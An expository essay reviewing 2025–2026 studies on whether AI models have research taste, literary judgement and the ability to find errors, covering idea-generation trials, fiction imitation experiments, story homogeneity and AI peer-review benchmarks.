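In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave each of 43 researchers a randomly chosen idea on a topic the researcher had picked. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers on the same 1-to-10 scales that earlier reviewers had used to score the ideas as proposals. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers of the papers knew whether an idea came from a human or the system.

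| Average score | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower once people had carried them out. With only 43 projects, the final human lead could be due to chance. The larger drop in scores for the AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures, and it matters more because it means reviewers were too optimistic about the AI ideas in particular when they read the proposals.

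For example, one AI idea was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which reviewers of the proposal found exciting. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an automatic grader to save time and money, and a reviewer of the paper then complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost their planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Removing those six didn't change the result, so impractical plans explain only a small part of it. The rest seems to come from reviewers assuming that a method would work until they saw the results.

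Proposal scores were mostly poor predictors of the finished projects' scores. For the AI ideas, more exciting proposals even tended to become less exciting papers. If that holds for proposals in general, a model that matched the experts on TASTE would still not predict well which projects succeed.

### The kinds of ideas that models propose

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so more recent comparisons matter more. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier studies that each of 11,683 published papers built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies, asked for a new idea, and sorted the models' ideas and the papers' own ideas into types.

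Depending on the model, 47–64% of its ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed joining, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2% of the human ones. People were far more likely to replace one faulty part of a method or to separate two things that earlier work had confused. In an invented example, a model given papers on flood forecasting and image compression might propose a unified framework for both, while a person might notice that the forecasts fail at river mouths and ask why.

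Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers moved their ideas slightly further from the human pattern. Switching on their reasoning mode also moved their ideas further from it, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for one small model and from 52% to 59% for a larger one. Neither result is what one would expect under the memory view, since the models had more information or more room to work.

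Two features of the test probably exaggerate the difference. The prompt gives a model several papers and asks for a gap across them, which encourages it to connect them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. The human ideas had also all been published, and people may think of many unified frameworks that they drop before that stage.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and measured how often these matched papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers about 18% as often as the papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approach. For instance, some language models pass each word to a few of many specialist sub-networks, and loading the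 right ones is slow. One human paper retrained the component that chooses the sub-networks so that it would reuse those already loaded. An agent instead proposed predicting which sub-networks the model would need and loading them early, without changing the model.

Matching published work is an odd measure of taste, since an original idea would match nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents without knowing their source. The agents' proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 71 for the human papers, but trailed by only 4 points on presentation. Llama 4 Scout had the most matches but the worst ratings from human reviewers. The proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, which makes it less likely that they were good ideas people had overlooked.

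The reviewers marked 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so they weren't blind in practice. The human papers also had an advantage, since people seldom write up an idea that failed. The six models didn't include any of the strongest, such as Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that giving smaller models more background, or asking them for more proposals, doesn't fix their ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier models.

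### Choosing the next experiment

Once a project is under way, a researcher repeatedly has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* measures this on eight machine-learning tasks, each with 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model chooses an experiment, reads a report on the results and chooses again. The measure is how much computing an expert would need to match the model:

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

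$C$ is the number of processor hours each side took to reach the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, $m$ is 2. The benchmark averages these ratios over repeated runs and over tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a ratio of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Fable 5.1 reached about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may only have equalled them. Among frontier models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores, which ignore the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Recent gains therefore come mainly from reaching a good result with fewer hours of experiments, which helps a laboratory that is short of computing but doesn't necessarily mean better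 discoveries.

The tasks were designed to be easy to check and to give results quickly. This seems to matter a great deal, since Opus 5, released a little earlier than Opus 5.5, did no better than guessing on TASTE. The learning-signal view predicts such a contrast. But quick results also help the model while it works, as they do in software, so training isn't necessarily the cause.

Asking for a prediction before the experiment runs isolates judgement better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict each new score from the idea and the code. Opus 5.5 was the best predictor. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation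 in the real results ($R^2=0.49$). Bansal and colleagues calculate that always running the idea it ranked highest would capture about $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the gain from running the best one.

The models' predictions are useful but limited. Their $R^2$ ranged from 0.94 on spotting toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and every model underestimated the largest effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2, so it would undervalue the ideas that matter most. There was no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

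Forecasts can also save compute on training runs already in progress. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol forecast which pretraining run would finish best. Relative to keeping whichever runs were currently ahead, using its forecasts led to nearly the best result with 33.5% less training budget in one set of comparisons and 42.6% less in another. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its forecasts were no better than keeping the current leaders.

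### Training on editors' decisions and citations

If judging ideas lacks a learning signal, the record of what researchers did with past ideas could supply one. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired papers from the same field and period, 720,341 pairs in all, and used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper in each pair. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training.

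The lead of 1.1 points is smaller than the error on either score, and GPT-5.4 was four points ahead on computer science papers. So the result doesn't show that frontier models need this training, though GPT-5.4 may have remembered which older papers became famous. There is better evidence that the training taught something more general than one field's preferences. Training on computer science alone raised the same model's accuracy in other fields, and a model trained on citations also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting conference reviewers' scores.

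Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to score research ideas, and trained another model to produce ideas that the judge rated highly. The new model's ideas beat those of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 54% of comparisons on average. Other AI models made those comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues' trial is a reason to wait for that before concluding that the new model's ideas are better.

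In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) judged research ideas by the journals that published them instead of by citations. They reduced each paper to its research question and theory, and the task was to predict which of four tiers its journal belonged to. In management research, frontier models averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6%, excluding ties. A small model got 59.2% after fine-tuning on 4,479 examples, which took about an hour on one processor.

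An easily obtained training signal took a small model past both experts and frontier models, which supports the learning-signal view. But a second test suggests that much of the skill was present before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues showed models two papers and asked which had appeared in the better journal. GPT-4.1 got 76.0% right before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. Guessing gives 50%, so the original model already had about three-quarters of the trained model's margin over chance. GPT-5.2 got 78.7% with no special training.

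The models could mostly tell better papers from worse ones, then, but their cutoffs between tiers didn't match the field's. Six of the 11 frontier models never put any paper in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of papers in a single tier. A model could score much higher by learning to use all four tiers, without getting better at judging papers. Fine-tuning a copy on shuffled labels would measure how much of the gain came from this, because the copy would still learn that all four tiers are equally common.

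It's also unclear what the fine-tuned models learned about quality. Journals specialise, so a model can score better by recognising the topics that prestigious journals print. Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning would then do better than guessing, since they have read a great deal about which journals are prestigious. But a model can know that a journal is prestigious without being able to tell from a summary that a paper appeared in it. The editors judged ideas from descriptions that left out the methods and results, which they would normally read, and they hardly agreed with one another about the exact tier.

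Citations and journal tiers record how researchers received an idea, and a field can be wrong for a long time. Whether an idea worked is a signal closer to the truth. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned models of 8 billion parameters to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark, and their predictions held up when the ideas were reworded. This kind of training only works for ideas that have already been tested on a benchmark, which excludes most of the questions in TASTE.

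In these experiments, small models quickly got better at judging ideas with a few thousand examples, which is evidence against the view that models lack a basic ability to do so. The experiments don't settle whether the models had lacked data or a signal, because an editor's decision supplies both.

### Who chose the direction in the 2026 proofs

The strongest evidence that models have research taste comes from mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI proved several theorems that had defeated specialists for decades, which a system that always proposed combining two existing methods would be unlikely to do. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof of it uses a completely new construction. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study rarely found concrete approaches of this kind.

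The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear-cut case. Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. His guidance therefore came early, when taste probably matters most. Without a record of the directions he rejected, outsiders can't tell how much the proof depended on it. Similarly, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that produced Google DeepMind's December proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a prediction about the statistics of certain objects in number theory.

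Researchers already considered these problems worth solving. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and other researchers had singled out the Unique Games and Cohen–Lenstra conjectures as important. The proofs are therefore evidence about choosing an approach to a known problem, but they don't test the ability to choose which problem to work on.

Machines may also need less taste than people to do mathematics. A mathematician who can pursue only a few approaches in a year has to choose them well. A system that can try thousands of steps and have a computer check them can succeed despite many bad choices, as long as some are good. It still needs ideas, but its successful proofs are weaker evidence of good judgement. It would lose most of this advantage in a field where a team needs six months to discover each bad choice.

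## Literary quality

Readers can judge a page of fiction in minutes, but they disagree, especially when some have trained as writers and others haven't. AI has caught up with trained writers on single passages of up to 450 words, but only when the model has first been fine-tuned on a good author's books. It hasn't caught up on whole novels or on variety from one story to the next.

A judge can assess style (how the sentences are made) and voice (the sense that one particular person is speaking) from a few hundred words. Judging plot requires the whole story, including the ending. How surprising a story seems depends on what else the judge has read. Variety only shows across many pieces, so editors and prize juries, who read submissions by the hundred, may notice repetition that someone who reads a single story can't.

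### Imitating fifty authors

The most careful comparison is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes $75 a passage to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, with three writers assigned to each author. The writers had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, a detailed description of the passage's content, and no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, worked from the same instructions.

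The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's words. They left out of the training data the original passages whose content the writers had to cover.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They compared one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written one or, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours AI.

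| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: chose AI | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained, closeness to author | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, closeness to author | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose AI a share $p$ of the time,

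$$\text{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

The second formula gives the percentages for the prompted models and reproduces the percentages Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the fine-tuned models. Trained readers chose the human passage between 2.5 and 2.8 times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing.

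After fine-tuning, the trained readers' preference for AI on quality was real but modest. The odds ratio of 1.87 has a 95% interval of 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52% to 63% of choices. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the reversal is based on 30 pieces of AI writing. The human passages were imitations by graduate writers, not original work by authors such as Atwood, which the researchers left out because readers might have recognised it.

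Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000. The $81 covers only the raw text, not the work of steering the model and editing the result into a book.

### Why trained and general readers disagree

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 general readers had to give for their choices. General readers mostly wanted writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own style is known for long sentences. The writers quoted particular lines, and they cared about point of view and whether the passage explained what the characters' actions had already made clear.

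In one pair of passages about a man called Kant, a trained reader praised the second for its odd, slangy voice, which let his self-mockery come through. A general reader noticed the same voice but preferred the first passage because the second needed rereading.

Trained readers have probably also seen more of AI's stock phrases. Among the prompted passages, they tended to like a passage less when the detection program Pangram rated it more likely to be machine-written. This link was much weaker for general readers. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A measure of the clichés in a passage explained about 16% of the link between detection and dislike before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

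The trained readers weren't fully confident in their standard. When they learned weeks later that they had sometimes chosen AI writing, one worried about having looked for "just readability" and favored the easier passage over the more original one.

### What fine-tuning changed

The size of an author's collected works made almost no difference to how well the fine-tuned model did, which is hard to square with the data view that the model needed to see more of the author. General-purpose models have also already been trained on a vast number of novels. According to court documents that Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, Anthropic obtained about five million books from one pirate library alone. The reversal happened even though the fine-tuning data contained only finished books, which also counts against the more careful view that models lack the process behind the novels, meaning the drafts and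 an editor's notes.

More likely, GPT-4o could already write much better prose than it produced by default, and fine-tuning showed it which prose to write. This favours a slightly altered version of the learning-signal view, in which the usual training signal points towards the wrong style. It is also a case of elicitation. Twenty excerpts in the prompt weren't enough to bring the ability out, and fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens on average. The human writers didn't have this extra exposure to the author's writing, unless they already knew it well.

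The study did not include a model fine-tuned on mediocre fiction. If trained readers liked such a model's writing nearly as much as that of a model fine-tuned on good fiction, the improvement would come mainly from losing the assistant's habits rather than from learning good prose.

Training on rubric scores can also improve a model's fiction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to continue stories that stop mid-scene, using rubrics as the reward. In a blind comparison, the trained model's continuations beat the original model's by 19 to 1. However, the researchers were the judges, and beating the original model is much easier than beating a novelist.

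### Quizzes and prizes

Blind tests on the public are mostly consistent with the 2025 study. Fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by established authors, and 964 voters preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. In a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared passages and chose AI 54% of the time. That lead is small, but with so many readers it isn't due to chance.

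In a 2026 Villanova University study, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Readers often rated the AI stories higher, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). With only three stories from each source, one good human story could have changed the result.

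For short pieces, the gap between AI and human writing has closed among general readers, who now lean towards AI. Among trained readers, it has closed for fine-tuned models imitating a known author. It may also have closed for models working from a prompt alone, depending on how much they have improved since 2024. Rerunning the same test with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

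Prizes are weaker evidence, because it is rarely clear how much the AI did. Japan's Hoshi award for short fiction allows AI, and Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 were partly AI-made, as were three of the four winners in the general division. But the grand prize winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, and another winner fixed ChatGPT's pronouns and broken logic, then wrote a new ending.

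The AI detector Pangram concluded that "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, involved at least some AI. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. Detectors can also miss AI writing, as Pangram did with nearly all of the passages from fine-tuned models.

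### Sameness across stories

A model can win every pairwise comparison of stories while writing much the same story each time. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with references to lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The four models hardly differed.

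Models' stories resemble one another in plot as well as in names. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had written in response to prompts on Reddit. The models' plots were more alike than the human plots, and frontier models in particular converged on a kind of average story. Telling the models what to avoid or making their word choice more random didn't fix this.

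*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared longer human and AI stories, of about 5,000 words. A model inferred a prompt from each of 10,272 published stories, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote stories from those prompts. A classifier given only the narrative choices, not the style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating the human stories from the AI ones. AI stories tended to follow a single tidy plot and spell out their themes, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more morally doubtful heroes.

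Separately built models write similar stories, even repeating details such as lighthouses, so the similarity is not just a result of comparing one model with many people. Twenty stories by one novelist would probably resemble one another too, but one model may write for hundreds of millions of people. Russell and colleagues used more than 10,000 different prompts, and the AI stories still clustered together while the human ones varied more. This addresses a stronger objection, that Hamilton and Mimno used only five prompts and a wider range might bring out more variety.

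### How average preferences flatten style

Developers usually finish training by having people choose between pairs of answers, then making the preferred answers more likely. If 40 of 100 readers love a strange story and the other 60 would rather have a competent one, training favors the competent story, because the comparisons don't record how strongly the 40 felt.

Training then exaggerates the result. If it rewards a high average score $r(x)$ for story $x$ but penalises drifting away from the original model $\pi_0$, the best the model can do is

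$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Take a model that writes ten kinds of story equally often. Readers give one kind 7.2 out of 10 and the other nine 7.0. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the favoured kind gains a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, over the rest, and its share rises from 10% to 86%. A preference that readers would barely notice in themselves has nearly wiped out the other nine kinds.

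Hamilton and Mimno's evidence fits this account. The lighthouse words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in a preference dataset that all current models have probably used. Even there, such stories are a small minority.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used 1,389 very short stories to compare models before and after this later training. The training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. If that holds for larger models, they may still be able to recognise less predictable stories even though they now rarely write them, and developers could use that ability.

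Average taste may not be the only cause. Developers also train assistants to be honest, helpful and direct, but novelists need to write liars and unreliable narrators. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) blame this training for prose that over-explains its characters and settles conflicts too quickly. Their start-up, Pageshift Entertainment, fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 public-domain novels, teaching it to expand a prompt into a plan and the plan into the original text. They report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The company is selling the approach it tested, but the result is consistent with the 2025 study.

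### Novels

A 450-word passage can't show whether a character changes believably or whether a mystery introduced in chapter 3 is resolved satisfyingly in chapter 30, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged. They thought the models of their time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent without human help, though they expected this to change.

Ratings of AI-written books can overstate the books' quality. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), university volunteers rated such books 4.45 out of 5 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement. But each volunteer read only five sampled passages from a book, so the ratings could miss plot problems between passages. *AutoFiction*, a platform with 41 books, publishes AI novels and collects readers' comments. Its early readers found interesting ideas and descriptions but also weak dialogue, repeated concepts and poor coherence over long stretches.

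The best test here gives only mild support to the view that poor memory holds back models' fiction. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared a system that keeps organised notes on its fictional world with a plain model that had the whole story so far in its context window. Readers gave the notes system 84.5 out of 100 overall and the plain model 80.1. The plain model was slightly ahead on coherence, 88 to 86, and furthest behind on style and creativity, 72 to 82. The test used only five story openings, so the differences could easily be noise. Still, access to the full text did not lead the plain model to write good prose.

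People do buy novels written partly by AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matched 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon to their daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, though some sold at commercial scale. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so buyers didn't know. In the blog post *If you think AI can write your book* (2026), Bransford describes agents and journals overwhelmed by bad AI submissions. He says AI isn't good at writing a book, though it has some interesting ideas. Bransford edits and advises human writers for a living, so he has a stake in the question.

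### Whether literary merit has a standard

One objection is that literary merit has no fixed standard, so there is no gap to measure. General readers liked the AI passages and trained readers didn't, and on this view nothing makes the trained readers right. In the dispute over Lawrence's quiz, *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, an essay by a critic of the test, calls the AI story that won the vote atrocious and finds only one of the eight stories competent, a human one. Such complete disagreement could suggest that the voters and the critic are both merely reporting what they like.

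Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did about the writing quality of the prompted passages. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.08 for general readers. Two trained readers picked the same passage roughly 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. On the fine-tuned passages, the trained readers agreed even more, at 0.67. A majority of them still chose the human passage in 34 of the 90 pairs, often citing the same flaw or image, so their agreement did not come simply from preferring the AI passages.

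The editors could agree and still be wrong. All 28 editors lived in the United States and nearly all had come through the same kind of programme, so they may have learned the same preferences. Adding editors from several countries would test that. But a standard that practitioners share is enough for a comparison with skilled practitioners, even if ordinary readers can't see the faults they find.

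The complaint that models' stories are too alike doesn't depend on a standard of literary merit. If no taste is better than another, there is no reason for every story to suit the average taste, so people who think taste is entirely arbitrary should object most.

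## Finding errors

Errors should be easier to study than literary quality, because whether a proof contains a mistake has a definite answer. Finding errors can mean finding faults in someone else's work, noticing one's own mistakes, or judging whether a finished job is good enough to accept. Models now find faults in other people's papers roughly as well as expert referees do, but they are much less reliable at the other two skills.

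### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can miss a real error or report one that isn't there. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is $TP/(TP+FN)$ and precision is $TP/(TP+FP)$, where $TP$ is the number of real errors reported, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. Suppose an engineering report contains ten errors. One reviewer raises eight points, six of them real, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. Another raises 45 points, nine of them real, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 20%. If the author needs ten minutes to check each point, the first review takes 80 minutes to check and the second takes seven and a half hours. The second may still be the better review if a missed error could be dangerous,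 as in a report on a bridge.

Precision is harder to measure than recall, and many tests measure only recall. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 known errors, and counted any other error a model reported as a false alarm. But a paper may contain errors that nobody has listed, so this can make precision look worse than it is.

### Where an outside check decides

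Models are best at finding errors that can be confirmed by a test outside the model. In the search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, an agent that suspects a program crashes on very long names can enter a name of 10,000 characters and see what happens. If the program crashes, the flaw is real. If nothing happens, the agent can drop the idea before it wastes anyone's time. Precision can therefore be high even if most of the agent's suspicions are wrong. Recall is still unknown, because the program may have other flaws no matter how many attacks succeed.

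In formal proof, a mathematician or a model writes the proof in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The model can make thousands of false steps, because the checker rejects them, and a proof that the checker accepts contains no wrong steps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

Most mathematics is still written in prose, and models have become useful there too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in each of five papers, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, whose last calculation he had long been unsure about. The sample is tiny, though, and nobody knows how many errors the AI missed.

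Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, measured recall on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single run, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The best system of 2025 had found 21.1%, but its grader was stricter, which accounts for part of the rise.

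Google's tool divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in analysis, a single model run accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a proof, so the tool in effect gave readers an independent way to check its finding.

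Running a model many times is an inefficient way to find errors. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 issues, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that the critical error isn't among them.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

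Most research papers contain claims that no program can fully check. To measure a system's recall on these papers, researchers plant errors in real ones and count how many the system reports.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly wrong decimal to a cited study with its conclusion reversed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics.

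| Test | Best system's recall | Recall of all systems or models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% | – |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 71.6% | 83.3% |

The strongest models in these tests were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so models released in the autumn may do better. Pooling results from several models helps because different models find different errors. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found no new errors.

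Seven of the errors Litvak planted were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. He had deleted from one paper the statement that the authors reported every measure they took, which protects readers against authors who publish only the results that worked. A reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it's missing. Litvak expects a careful reviewer would ask about it, but no people took his test.

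Users of these tools complain mainly about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false positives and trivial points. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers had faults of their own, but an author would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find out.

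Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but for flags about mathematics the figure was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. This looks very different from Castillo-Ramirez's five out of five. He had a newer model, but the measurement may also be inaccurate, because Zubeldia's team graded these flags with the mathematics module of their own review tool.

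### How expert referees compare

People also miss many errors. When researchers planted nine significant errors in reports of medical trials, peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a test in which GPT-4 found seven of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers. The models in the table are several generations newer than GPT-4, so they would probably find more errors than most referees, but none of the three tests included people.

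*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in papers that had passed review at leading AI conferences and journals. Experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The referees had evidently let these mistakes through, although many referees don't see recalculating tables as their job.

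The best direct comparison of human and AI reviewers covers criticism in general. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
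|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best referees were right more often, but more of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worthwhile. The comparison probably favors the models slightly, because each could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human referees made about nine on average, and a reviewer limited to five will drop the weak ones. On the other hand, these models are about a year old.

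People still do better where specialist knowledge matters. Kim and colleagues found that the models often misjudged the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplements, and exaggerated small faults. Two AI reviewers raised the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered only 46% of what the human reviewers had said.

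### Accepting or rejecting finished work

Acceptable work has to do the job the client wanted, as well as being free of listed errors, and somebody has to inspect it the way the client would.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate grading for the Remote Labor Index, its test of freelance projects. It built a judge from a frontier agent that inspects the AI's work and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about the same share of older models' projects as people had, roughly 3%. They then gave it work by two models it had not seen before.

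| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the judge accepted 43. Even if those 43 included all 15, the other 28 were wrong, so the judge's precision was at most 35%. A client who trusted it would have paid for about two bad projects for every good one. For Opus 4.8, its precision was at most 44%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress.

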